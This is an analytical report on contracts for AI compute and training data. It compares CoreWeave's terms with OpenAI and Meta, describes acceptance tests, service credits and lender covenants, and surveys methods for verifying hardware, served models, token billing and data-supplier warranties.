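OpenAI can end the agreement if CoreWeave commits a material breach and doesn't fix it in time. CoreWeave gets more time if it has started fixing the breach, keeps making its best efforts and can finish by a later deadline. A customer that hasn't paid its fees never gets this extension. If OpenAI ends the agreement, CoreWeave must keep providing the machines for a transition period. This makes termination less drastic, because OpenAI has time to find another supplier.

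### How Meta's terms differ

Meta signed its agreement 17 months before OpenAI did, and its rights are weaker on most of the points that affect payment.

| Issue | OpenAI (2025) | Meta (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance promised | In accordance with the documentation and order form | "Materially" in accordance with the documentation |
| Remedy for breach of that promise | Damages up to a cap, or termination for an unfixed material breach | Termination and a refund of unused prepayments |
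| Withholding and offset | Banned | Banned in the same words |
| Suspension for non-payment | Only over undisputed fees | No exception for disputed fees |
| Fees during events outside CoreWeave's control | Stop for services not performed | Stop only after a blacked-out waiting period |
| Debt if CoreWeave terminates for the customer's breach | Terms partly blacked out; CoreWeave must try to resell the capacity | All remaining fees, minus any resale income |

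Suppose Meta has prepaid $60 million for the next six months and the machines run 20% slower than the documentation promises. Under CoreWeave's terms, Meta has to show a material breach and give CoreWeave time to fix it. If CoreWeave doesn't, Meta can end the contract and get back the unused part of the $60 million. The service levels, which CoreWeave didn't publish, might give Meta a credit in the meantime, but it can't keep the machines and claim $12 million for the breach of warranty.

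Leaving could also be expensive. Clause 9(b) of Meta's agreement excludes "cover", the extra cost of buying a replacement elsewhere. If Meta was paying $10 million a month and a comparable cluster costs $14 million, it can't recover the $4 million difference from CoreWeave. OpenAI's agreement doesn't name cover among the excluded losses, so OpenAI could argue that such a difference is an ordinary direct loss.

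Meta does have one useful argument about payment, because by default its fees fall due only after it receives a "correct and valid invoice". If CoreWeave bills Meta for machines it never supplied, Meta can argue that the invoice is incorrect and the fee isn't yet due. This helps with billing errors but probably not with poor performance, because an invoice for slow machines may still be correct.

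Neither agreement's main text includes a general right to audit CoreWeave's machines or records. Meta can make reasonable requests for information about CoreWeave's privacy and security practices, and can restrict CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if CoreWeave doesn't cooperate. OpenAI can ask CoreWeave about its security standards and run its own security tests, including attempts to break in. It must give CoreWeave the results and treat most of them as CoreWeave's confidential information, so it couldn't freely warn other customers about what it found. Because these rights concern security, they wouldn't help either customer check whether CoreWeave had measured uptime correctly, although the unpublished exhibits may contain further rights.

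### Testing before the fee begins

IREN's contract with Microsoft lets the customer test GPUs before it starts paying the monthly fee. Sean, drawing on IREN's filings, describes a process with five steps:

1. IREN runs diagnostics on the GPUs, benchmarks of their computing speed (including two called HPL-MxP and HPCG) and tests of how fast they exchange data (including one called NCCL).
2. Microsoft gets five days to test them.
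3. If Microsoft stays silent, it has accepted the GPUs, provided that a minimum number were ready for testing.
4. If they fail, IREN has 15 business days to fix them, and the process repeats.
5. The monthly fee starts once Microsoft has accepted the minimum number for that tranche, or stage of the delivery. GPUs that it hasn't accepted stay off the bill.

The public contract lists the types of test but not the pass marks or the minimum number of GPUs, so outsiders can see that Microsoft had a chance to test the machines but not how demanding the tests were. IREN announced in August 2026 that Microsoft had accepted the first of four deployments, but it did not publish the test results.

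Boost Run, another GPU rental company, has a similar contract with Cohere, a language model developer. As Sean explains, Cohere's test period begins when Boost Run gives notice that a rack is ready and supplies an NVIDIA report covering NVIDIA's reference design for the rack, the NCCL results and a trial run of a model. Cohere then has seven business days to respond. If the rack fails, Boost Run has 20 business days to fix it, Cohere gets another seven business days to respond, and Boost Run gets a second repair period of 20 business days. If both companies use all of their time, Cohere can go more than ten weeks without owing a monthly fee for that rack.

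Cohere can lose this protection by staying silent or by running production work on the rack, because both count as acceptance. Test runs don't count. If Cohere starts training a commercial model on the third day because it is behind schedule, it has probably accepted the rack, even if its engineers haven't finished their checks.

Data-centre companies use similar procedures for their services. eStruxture (2026) gives a customer three business days to report deficiencies in writing. It then corrects them, sends a new notice and repeats the process. But eStruxture can invoice one-off charges once the customer signs the order, so the customer may owe money before there is anything to test.

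### Why a ban on set-off doesn't defeat the test

Bans on withholding and set-off apply to amounts that are due. If a fault appears before acceptance, the monthly fee isn't due yet, so the customer can leave it unpaid without breaching the contract, estimating its losses or giving notice of a deduction. If the same fault appears after acceptance, the customer owes the full fee and, under a contract like OpenAI's, has to claim damages separately.

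The test can give a supplier good reason to repair faults quickly, even if nobody threatens to sue. If Microsoft pays its $9.7 billion evenly over five years for four equal deployments, each deployment brings IREN about $40 million a month. A failed test followed by 15 business days of repairs would delay about $28 million of billing. TechInformed reports that IREN has unconditionally guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations under the $5.8 billion purchase of equipment from Dell. IREN also arranged to borrow $3.65 billion at an average rate of 6% (IREN, 2026), which will cost about $18 million a month in interest once the loan is fully drawn.

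Acceptance doesn't protect money the customer has already paid. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Microsoft pays IREN 20% of each tranche's value before its delivery date, and IREN credits that money against fees after the 24th month. The prepayments total about $1.9 billion, or roughly a year's fees. Sean notes that a missed acceptance can lead to a refund, but a refund is only useful if the supplier still has the money.

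Some customers now prepay more. In November 2026, IREN announced a five-year contract with an unnamed customer that would prepay 90% of the cost of the GPUs, compared with 33% for Microsoft, measured the same way. Cape Fear Advisors estimate, using an illustrative cost breakdown from IREN, that the new prepayment is about a third of the total contract value. That customer can still refuse to start paying the monthly fee if the machines fail their test, but it already has much more money at stake.

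A test also checks the machines only once, so if a GPU passes in August and becomes unreliable in October, the customer has to rely on the service levels and warranties. Some contracts may not include a test at all. Sean reports that CoreWeave's committed contracts generally start on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the named capacity, and that the company's quarterly report describes no customer test. A customer whose fee starts on a fixed date needs a contract that states what happens if the machines aren't ready.

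### Payment for late delivery

The monthly fee doesn't start until the customer accepts the cluster, but this doesn't compensate the customer for waiting. If a cluster arrives three weeks late, the customer owes nothing for those weeks but may lose much more than those fees because its own product is delayed.

A contract can cover the buyer's loss from late delivery by setting a daily payment. If the supplier owes $500,000 a day and delivers three weeks late, the buyer is entitled to $10.5 million without proving what the delay cost. New York courts generally enforce a term like this if the real loss would be hard to calculate and the agreed amount is a reasonable estimate of it. They don't enforce an amount so large that it is simply a punishment.

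If the contract bans set-off and the supplier refuses to pay the $10.5 million, the customer may have to keep paying the full monthly fee while it sues. A term that reduces the price by $500,000 for each day of delay would protect the customer better, because the deducted amount never becomes due.

### What service credits cover

Once the monthly fee has started, a service credit may be the only compensation for downtime. CoreWeave's public terms set a target of 99% uptime for customers in one region and limit credits to half of the month's bill. On those terms, a developer renting 1,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each would pay $2.16 million for a 30-day month and could receive at most $1.08 million in credits.

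Suppose an outage stops a developer's training run, and the developer must restart from the last checkpoint, a copy of the model saved three hours earlier. The developer pays for the idle machines and then pays to repeat three hours of work. Suppose also that each day of delay costs it $1 million in sales.

| | Seven-hour outage | Five-day outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent for idle machines | $21,000 | $360,000 |
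| Repeating lost work | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Sales lost through the delay | About $420,000 | About $5.1 million |
| Largest possible credit | None | $1.08 million |

The seven-hour outage earns no credit because 99% uptime allows slightly more than seven hours of downtime. In the five-day case, the maximum credit is almost three times the wasted rent, though the actual credit could be much smaller. Even the maximum covers only about a fifth of the total loss, and the terms exclude lost sales. The developer can spend the credit only on more CoreWeave services, so it is worth little to a customer that wants to leave.

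How a supplier measures downtime can matter more than the uptime percentage it promises. A large training run often needs all of its machines at once, so one failure can stop the rest. If two of a customer's 100 DGX Cloud systems are down all month, NVIDIA has still delivered 98% of the promised system-hours and met its 95% target, but a run that needs all 100 can't continue until the customer finds spares or reorganises the work. NVIDIA also ignores outages of less than an hour, so 20 separate half-hour failures wouldn't count against it.

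These measures work better for a website, where losing 2% of the machines may reduce capacity by only about 2%. A developer training a large model would get better protection from a credit based on the number of hours the whole cluster was usable, or on the number of interruptions.

### Paying for unused capacity

A developer that reserves machines may owe the fees even if it stops using them, which is called a take-or-pay commitment. The clearest example is in the termination terms of Meta's agreement with CoreWeave. If CoreWeave ends the agreement because Meta breached it, Meta owes the remaining fees for the full term, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the reserved servers or renting them to someone else.

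Suppose Meta has 24 months left at $10 million a month and withholds one payment because it believes the machines are faulty. If Meta is wrong and CoreWeave terminates, Meta owes $240 million for the remaining term. If CoreWeave then earns $150 million by reusing the servers, Meta's debt falls to $90 million. The agreement allows CoreWeave to reuse the servers but doesn't expressly require it to try. OpenAI's contract requires CoreWeave to use its best efforts to sell or transfer them, though not on commercially unreasonable terms.

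New York's highest court enforced a comparable clause in *Truck Rent-A-Center v. Puritan Farms 2nd* (1977). A milk company stopped paying about three years into a seven-year lease of delivery trucks, complaining that the owner hadn't maintained them properly. The courts rejected its excuse, and it owed half of the remaining rent, as the lease provided. A compute customer that stops paying over a disputed fault takes a similar risk.

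### Why lenders care about payment terms

Compute suppliers often borrow to buy GPUs and repay the loans from their customers' fees. OpenAI's agreement lets CoreWeave tell certain lenders about the deal if OpenAI gets notice first, and Meta's agreement makes it harder for Meta to object if CoreWeave transfers the contract to an affiliate to finance an order. A ban on withholding fees makes them more predictable and therefore better security for a loan.

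CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) shows what lenders monitor on a loan tied to a different OpenAI agreement, dated March 2025. CoreWeave's subsidiary must show that the amounts it billed or received over three months, plus any new money from its owners, come to at least 85% of the projected cash from the contract. If the projection is $300 million and the subsidiary bills $240 million, its owners must add $15 million to reach the required $255 million. From 28 October 2026, the subsidiary can count new money toward the 85% in no more than three months out of any four.

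Because the calculation counts bills as well as payments, a cluster that CoreWeave can't yet bill for would lower the ratio sooner than an unpaid invoice would. Lenders in this deal therefore have an immediate interest in CoreWeave delivering on time, as well as in OpenAI paying. The calculation also compares the amounts billed in the first three months with the cash projected a year later, on what CoreWeave calls a "net 360 basis". This suggests OpenAI may have about 360 days to pay, which would give it a long time to discover a fault before paying.

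The loan can make it harder for the customer to renegotiate. CoreWeave's subsidiary may not change a material term of an important project contract in a way that seriously harms the lenders. Other changes that matter to the lenders may need a leading bank's consent, which it can't unreasonably refuse. These restrictions presumably cover the OpenAI agreement. If OpenAI asked for a new right to withhold fees when the network is slow, CoreWeave might need the bank's approval before agreeing.

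Lenders seem willing to finance contracts that let the buyer test the machines before paying. IREN announced in June 2026 that it had closed its $3.65 billion loan, secured by the GPUs and the fees under the Microsoft contract. Two agencies rated the debt investment grade, although Microsoft did not accept the first deployment until later that summer. IREN could draw about $1.55 billion of the loan in stages, so the lenders didn't have to advance everything at once. They could also expect little risk of Microsoft defaulting once its fees began. Lenders might be less willing to wait for a developer with a weaker credit rating to test and approve the machines.

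## How can a buyer check the compute it pays for?

The acceptance tests in Microsoft's and Cohere's contracts mostly measure speed. A customer may also want to check that the hardware exists, runs the agreed model and is in the agreed country. The evidence for these claims varies widely in cost and reliability, and some of it is too weak to justify withholding payment.

### Does the promised hardware exist?

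A customer that rents a whole cluster can log in to every machine, list the GPUs and compare the total with its order. This takes almost no effort, but a supplier that controls the software producing the list could make it show the wrong GPU model. Attestation, which is signed evidence of what device or software is running, is harder to fake because the signature depends on a secret key stored in the chip.

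*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes how a customer verifies a GPU. Each GPU has a secret key fused into its hardware and a certificate that identifies it as an NVIDIA product. The customer's software first checks a chain of five certificates. The GPU then derives a second key from the secret key and measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), and uses the second key to sign a report on its firmware and driver. If every check succeeds, the customer knows it is connected to a genuine GPU running that firmware.

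To count a cluster this way, the customer should collect the reports at about the same time and look for duplicates. Otherwise, a supplier could use the same 1,000 GPUs to produce the reports for 10,000.

Attestation takes few resources, but the supplier has to prepare its servers for it. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 needs a processor with its own secure mode and a compatible hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* reported that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s with this setup for production use. A buyer that wants attestation should ask for it before signing a contract.

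Attestation doesn't show that a genuine GPU is fast or healthy. It also provides little information about how the GPUs are connected. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), which tested NVIDIA's newer B300 servers, found that a customer could verify the processor and the GPUs' secure mode but not the supplier's software for managing the network between GPUs.

### Does it perform as stated?

The customer or supplier measures performance by running benchmarks, which are standard jobs with measurable results. Microsoft's contract with IREN includes HPL-MxP, which mainly measures arithmetic speed, and HPCG, which puts more strain on memory. A cluster also needs to pass the NCCL network test, because even fast GPUs are idle much of the time if the network is slow.

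The main cost of a test is machine time. At $3 an hour per GPU, a 24-hour test of 10,000 GPUs uses $720,000 of capacity that the supplier could otherwise have rented out. The contract should specify the software version, the number of machines and the length of the test, since changing any of them can change the result. Even then, a supplier can tune its machines for a benchmark it knows about, and a good score doesn't guarantee that the buyer's own model will run well.

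A fast machine can still have "silent data corruption", in which a hardware fault produces an incorrect result without an error message. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that the cause is usually a hidden defect that appears only under certain conditions or after enough stress. A GPU can therefore pass its acceptance test and start making errors months later. In the study's experiments, the faults pushed a model's parameters away from their correct values even though the training loss, the usual measure of progress, looked similar.

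Known cases of silent data corruption are fairly rare. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that it caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3. Google's Gemini team estimated that it could affect training every week or two, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). Neither figure can include undetected errors.

A developer can look for these errors by monitoring the training run, checking selected calculations or running the same work twice, which roughly doubles the cost. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) tested a cheaper method that flags suspicious updates to the model and repeats only the latest training step. The method limited the damage from faults they deliberately introduced into GPU calculations, but their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading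 developers' models.

A suspicious update isn't enough to support a claim against the supplier, because the developer's own software could have caused it. The developer needs to show that the same calculation gives the right answer on other GPUs and the wrong answer on the suspect GPU. A defect that appears only under certain conditions, for example at a certain temperature, may not appear again when an expert tests the GPU.

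### How much does a sample reveal?

A customer can run a short test on every node (a server, usually with several GPUs) but may be able to run a week-long stress test on only some of them. If a share *p* of the nodes is faulty and the customer tests *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty node is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 2% of the nodes are faulty and the customer tests 100, the chance is about 87%. The customer would have to test 149 nodes to reach 95%, and 228 to reach 99%.

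The calculation assumes that faults are independent and that the test always detects them. If the test detects a faulty node only half the time, the probability of finding a fault falls from 87% to 63%. Faults may also cluster, for example because one bad cable affects a whole rack. If the nodes in each rack are either all good or all faulty, testing ten nodes in each of ten racks gives only ten independent chances to find a fault, and the probability falls to 18%.

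It also assumes that the supplier doesn't know which nodes the customer will test. A supplier that knows can make sure those 100 work, and the customer will find no faults even if half of the others are broken. The customer should therefore draw the sample at random after the supplier has declared the whole cluster ready, and use attestation to confirm that nobody has swapped the machines.

Finding one faulty node doesn't necessarily prove a breach. If the contract allows 1% of nodes to be faulty, a cluster exactly at that limit has a 63% chance of showing at least one fault in a sample of 100. Failing clusters for a single fault would therefore penalize many suppliers that met the contract. If a cluster fails only when the buyer finds four or more faults, the chance of a false alarm drops to about 2%, but a cluster with 2% faulty nodes would fail only 14% of the time. The parties can improve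 both figures by testing more nodes.

### Is the provider running the agreed model?

An inference provider could secretly use a smaller model than the one it promised. It could also use a "quantized" version of the promised model, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and is cheaper to run. Quantization could breach a contract that promises full precision, though it isn't dishonest in itself.

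Several studies have found that some resellers appear to substitute one model for another. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, sent 55 test questions to 24 models through their developers' official services, 12 times each, and trained software to recognise each model from its answers. The software averaged 0.968 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It didn't mistake any of five other models for one it was trained to recognise.

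Lin and colleagues then tested ten gateways, which sell access to several companies' models through one service. The software identified 97% of the answers from OpenAI's official GPT-5 service as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. A low share is strong grounds for suspicion, but a customer can't work out from it what proportion of requests went to another model.

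In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied unofficial resellers that give access to models in places where the developers don't sell them. Of 24 model services from three popular resellers, 11 failed a test of the model's identity and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's service and about 37% through the resellers. These results can't be applied to established cloud companies. The researchers also stress that a match with another model supports, but doesn't prove, the claim that a reseller substituted it. Even proving substitution might not help the buyer much, since individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers the researchers found.

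Small or partial substitutions are harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained software to distinguish full-precision models from quantized ones by their text, and it did no better than guessing. They also tried a statistical test that compares a provider's answers with a reference set. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized model, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

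Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) had more success detecting partial substitution between different models in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*. Their test, IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings, because each model's answers are biased in their own way. They simulated a provider that sent 30% of requests to another model. With 80 queries, IRIS detected this 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The detection rate covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough to tell apart. The other 54 included close relatives from the same family, which are often the substitutes that would tempt a provider most.

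The formula for faulty nodes applies here too. Suppose 30% of answers come from a substitute and half of those look unusual for the promised model. Each query then has a 15% chance of revealing the substitution, and 20 queries have a 96% chance of revealing it at least once. But if the promised model itself gives an unusual answer 1% of the time, 20 queries will falsely flag 18% of honest providers. As with the nodes, a provider that recognises the test queries can send them to the promised model.

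IRIS also flagged differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between providers serving the same open model. The researchers attribute these to quantization and differing software. Unless the contract states the model's numerical precision, a customer that finds such a difference may have no claim for breach.

### Re-running sampled answers

A customer or auditor with a copy of the model can repeat some of the provider's work. Comparing the answers word for word doesn't work, because tiny rounding differences between machines can change the text. Cai and colleagues turned randomness off and compared providers' answers to 100 prompts with answers from their own copies of two models. No full set of 100 answers matched exactly.

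*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how far each token is from the one the reference copy would have chosen. The provider and auditor use the same seed, a number that fixes the random choices in an answer. More than 98% of tokens then match, and the auditor scores the remaining differences. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished models quantized to 4 bits from models run as promised almost perfectly. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a provider saving resources in a subtler way, by storing the model's working memory less precisely.

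This check takes little compute because the auditor processes a finished answer all at once, typically three to five times faster than generating it, and needs to check only a small sample. It also finds honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that made its models worse for weeks before anyone found it.

The method's main weakness is that the auditor needs the model's weights (its learned parameters), so outside customers can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5. Providers also have to reveal how they choose tokens and let customers set the random seed. Customers can avoid needing a seed by requesting answers with no randomness, but a provider could then behave well only on those requests.

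Providers could make re-running simpler by serving models in a way that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. *CoRun* (2026) reports identical results for 32 prompts on each of three models, whether the prompts ran alone or in a batch. Each answer had at most eight tokens, so this is a small demonstration.

A customer can also check the model through confidential computing, which isolates the customer's work from the provider's software. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. If that measurement covers the weights, the customer can compare it with a published fingerprint of the promised model. Cai and colleagues ran a small model on one H100 with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced total output by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. With a single request, it reduced output by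 about 15%.

*Confidential LLM Inference* notes that the H100's protection doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory or the fast links between GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt those links. With either chip, the customer has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider, and still needs someone to inspect the software whose measurement the chip signed.

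### Is the token count right?

A customer can prove some billing errors with only the price list, the usage record and the invoice. Lin and colleagues multiplied each gateway's reported tokens by its published prices and compared the total with the bill. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged the right amount, one charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8% too much.

The reported tokens themselves are much harder to check. The same text can have several token counts. For example, "Morocco" might be one token or three. The customer also often can't see all the text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains that major providers charge for the model's hidden reasoning but show customers only a summary.

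*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test for an auditor who knows the probabilities the model assigns to each token. For every answer, the auditor subtracts the expected number of tokens from the reported number. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and rises when the reported counts are higher than expected, and flags the provider once the score exceeds 20. In experiments with several open models, the test caught overcounting within about 70 answers and kept false alarms below 5%.

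That result doesn't hold for every dishonest provider. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that providers could overcharge and still pass three published audits, including this one, because the auditors relied on evidence the providers controlled. A customer that pays a large bill for hidden tokens would be better protected by having attested hardware count them, or by paying a fixed price per answer.

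### Can a supplier prove how it trained a model?

Most developers run their own training on rented machines, but one that pays another company to do it may want proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could provide this. It lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it.

These proofs are still slow even for inference. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds of preparation. For an answer of 2,000 tokens, that comes to about 18 days of proving and 23 days of preparation.

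Training is harder to prove because it involves far more calculation and each step depends on the last. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that one system, zkDL, can prove a training update in under a second, though only for a network of 10 million parameters. If proving time rose in proportion to the number of parameters, a one-second proof on that network would take about 11 hours on a model with 405 billion parameters, and a training run has many thousands of updates.

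The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes newer work on combining the proofs of many training steps, which could reduce the cost. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a more efficient proof for language models. An accepted proof shows that the model's committed weights produce a stated result, such as a loss value, on a given text. These methods are still research, and a contract for a large model can't realistically make payment depend on them yet. Even a perfect proof would verify only the calculation, not the trainer's right to use the data.

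### Is the hardware in the agreed place?

Privacy or export rules may require a customer to use machines in a particular country. The simplest check is to visit, which is reasonable for a dedicated cluster but useless for a service that moves work between data centres.

A remote check of a chip's location measures how quickly the chip replies to a "landmark" server in a known place. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 km away. If the server is in Dallas, that rules out Virginia but not Oklahoma. A slow reply proves very little, since the network may be busy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how measurements from several landmarks can narrow the location.

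The test depends on the chip's identity key. If someone extracted it, another device could answer in the chip's place, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection. It also notes that a landmark very close to the chip could give a precise location, but the customer would need to know that nobody had moved the landmark.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated checking a chip's location by network delay as highly feasible within two to four years, with relatively low precision. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a basic version already works on H100s and that NVIDIA is developing its own. Somebody would still have to pay for a network of trusted landmark servers near the main data-centre hubs. Until that network exists, a customer can probably use delay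 measurements to challenge a supplier's claim about which country or region the chips are in, but not to identify the building.

### When can payment depend on a test?

When a test decides whether millions of dollars are due, both sides need to agree on the threshold in advance. They could disagree about what "industry-standard performance" means, so the contract should set a measurable threshold, such as "at least 95% of this speed, on this benchmark, across 1,000 nodes for 24 hours." For inference, the contract should also name the exact model version and numerical precision.

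Both sides also need to know how often the test is wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, an honest provider tested every month has a 19% chance of failing at least once in a year. If payment stops only after a second, independent failure in the same month, the provider's chance of wrongly losing payment during the year is about 0.3%. However, requiring a second failure also reduces the share of cheats caught, from 85% to 72% in the case of a test that catches 85% the first time.

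The tester should have no stake in the result. A supplier wants its cluster to pass, and a customer that no longer needs the capacity may want it to fail. NVIDIA also has a stake when its report determines whether a cluster of its own GPUs passes. The parties can name an independent engineer and agree to accept the findings. The engineer needs access to the machines, and someone other than the supplier should choose the sample.

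Finally, the customer has to keep evidence it can use in a dispute. A provider can change its model at any time, so a customer that suspects a substitution in March can't prove it by testing in June. It needs dated records of the queries, answers, seeds and software versions, preferably signed by both sides or held by the tester, with enough detail for another expert to repeat the analysis.

| Test | Can payment depend on it now? |
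| --- | --- |
| Benchmarks and network tests at delivery | Yes, with a written pass mark |
| GPU attestation | Yes, for the chip's identity but not its speed |
| Re-running sampled answers | Yes, for open models if the provider shares its method and seeds |
| Recognising a model from its text | Only as a reason to investigate |
| Auditing token counts | Only if the evidence is outside the provider's control |
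| Measuring response delay to find a location | Not yet, except perhaps to rule out distant places |
| Proof of training | No |

A test that is too weak to justify withholding payment can still trigger a stronger one. For example, the contract could require the provider, after two failures of a cheap text test, to let an independent auditor re-run 10,000 tokens against the promised model within five days. The customer would keep paying in the meantime and would get a price reduction only if the auditor confirmed the substitution. Refusing the auditor access would itself be a breach.

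## What do training-data suppliers promise, and what follows if the promise is false?

Buyers of training data depend much more on the supplier's promises than buyers of compute, who can settle a dispute about a GPU's speed with a benchmark. Data suppliers make four main promises: that they have the right to license the data, that they collected it lawfully, that it is accurate or the work of competent people, and that they will keep it secure or sell it to nobody else.

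A supplier can keep one promise about a dataset and break another. A company that records customer-service calls may own the recordings but have broken California law, which requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded. A properly licensed photo archive can have the wrong captions. A set of excellent programming problems loses much of its value to a developer if the supplier also sells it to a competitor.

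A buyer can also be sued over how its supplier collected the data. In October 2025, the discussion website Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three companies it accused of scraping Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit alleges that the scrapers evaded Google's technical barriers and that Perplexity bought data from at least one of them. A developer buying scraped data would want a warranty covering the supplier's collection methods as well as its rights to the data.

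### How contracts narrow the promises

Free data usually comes with no promise. Creative Commons is a non-profit organisation that publishes standard copyright licences. Under version 1.0, the licensor warranted that it had secured the necessary rights, "to the best of Licensor's knowledge after reasonable inquiry". Creative Commons dropped that warranty from version 2.0 in 2004. Under version 4.0, the licensor offers the material "as-is and as-available" and disclaims any warranty of title, non-infringement or accuracy. A developer that trains on such material normally has no warranty claim if the person who uploaded it had no right to do so.

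Suppliers tend to promise more in paid licences, but most of these licences are confidential. Before its 2024 stock-market listing, Reddit disclosed that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, but its prospectus didn't set out the warranties.

The words "to the best of its knowledge" can remove most of a warranty's value. Suppose a broker sells 10,000 e-books with a promise that, to the best of its knowledge, it has the right to license them, and 2,000 turn out to be pirated. If the broker didn't know, it has kept its promise, even though the developer can't safely use a fifth of the books. If the promise also includes "after reasonable inquiry", the developer can ask what the broker checked. A broker that checked nothing is in breach, and the developer doesn't have to prove what the broker knew.

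An indemnity without a knowledge limit, such as the one in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, can protect the developer even when the supplier did not know its promise was false. But suppliers commonly exclude claims that arise because the customer modified the material or combined it with something else. While that exclusion makes sense for a software component, it could defeat the whole indemnity for training data, because developers almost always clean the data and mix it with other collections before training. The developer should therefore limit the exclusion to claims that would not have arisen from the supplied data alone.

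Suppliers also cap their liability, often at a year's fees, as CoreWeave does in its public terms. Some contracts set a higher cap for indemnities or leave them uncapped. Even with an uncapped indemnity, a developer can recover no more from a small broker than the broker's assets and insurance cover.

### Publishers, brokers and firms that commission work

The main risk depends on how the supplier got the data.

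| Promise | Publisher | Data broker | Firm that commissions expert work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right to license | Strong for employees' work, less certain for freelancers' | Depends on every earlier owner | Usually strong, if contributors assign their rights |
| Lawful collection | Seldom a problem for its own text | Often the main risk | Depends partly on how it treats its workers |
| Quality | Editors checked the text, but not for use in training | Often sold without checks | The main reason to buy, and the main risk |
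| Security or exclusivity | Often licenses the same archive to several developers | Usually sells to anyone | May serve competing laboratories and see their plans |

Even a respected publisher can be wrong about which rights it holds. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that publishers had infringed freelance writers' copyrights by putting articles they had bought for print into electronic databases without permission. A newspaper that licenses its archive for AI training faces the same question of whether contracts its freelancers signed decades ago cover the new use.

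HarperCollins reduced this risk by asking authors before it licensed their books. According to the Authors Guild, a writers' association, in 2024 the publisher offered a three-year licence for $5,000 per title, with the money split equally between publisher and author. Asking authors costs more than relying on an old contract, but it gives the publisher a signed permission for each book that it can show the developer.

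A firm that commissions new work can get an assignment of rights from each contributor as part of the job. It has more trouble proving that a human did the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers on a text-summarising task had used a language model. They studied only 44 workers, and better-paid experts may behave differently. Still, a developer has good reason to require a signed log of who wrote what.

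### Default rules where the contract is silent

Two international projects propose rules that would apply when a data contract doesn't address these questions. The American Law Institute (ALI) and the European Law Institute (ELI) wrote *Principles for a Data Economy* (2023) as guidance for courts, legislators and companies. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model commercial laws, is working on the *Draft model legislative provisions on contracts for the provision of data* (2026). Neither text is binding by itself, and both let the parties replace most of the rules with their own terms.

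Article 8 of the UNCITRAL draft sets quality rules for data that resemble those for goods. The data must match the agreed quantity, quality and description, and have the characteristics a recipient can reasonably expect in the circumstances. It must also suit any particular purpose the recipient made known, unless the recipient didn't rely on the supplier's skill or relied on it unreasonably. A hospital archive that told a developer its scans were suitable for training a diagnostic model could breach this rule if the scans lacked diagnoses. The data must also match any sample, and UNCITRAL's explanatory note counts a preview as a sample.

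The two texts differ most on the right to use the data. Under Principle 7 of the ALI/ELI text, a supplier that transfers data must put the recipient in a position to use it rightfully in the ways the recipient could reasonably expect, provided the supplier had notice of that expectation. This applies even if the supplier honestly believed it had the rights, so the broker with 2,000 pirated e-books would be in breach. Under the UNCITRAL draft, the broker's duty to deliver data free from third-party claims that impede its use would apply only if the broker "knew or could not have been unaware" of those claims.

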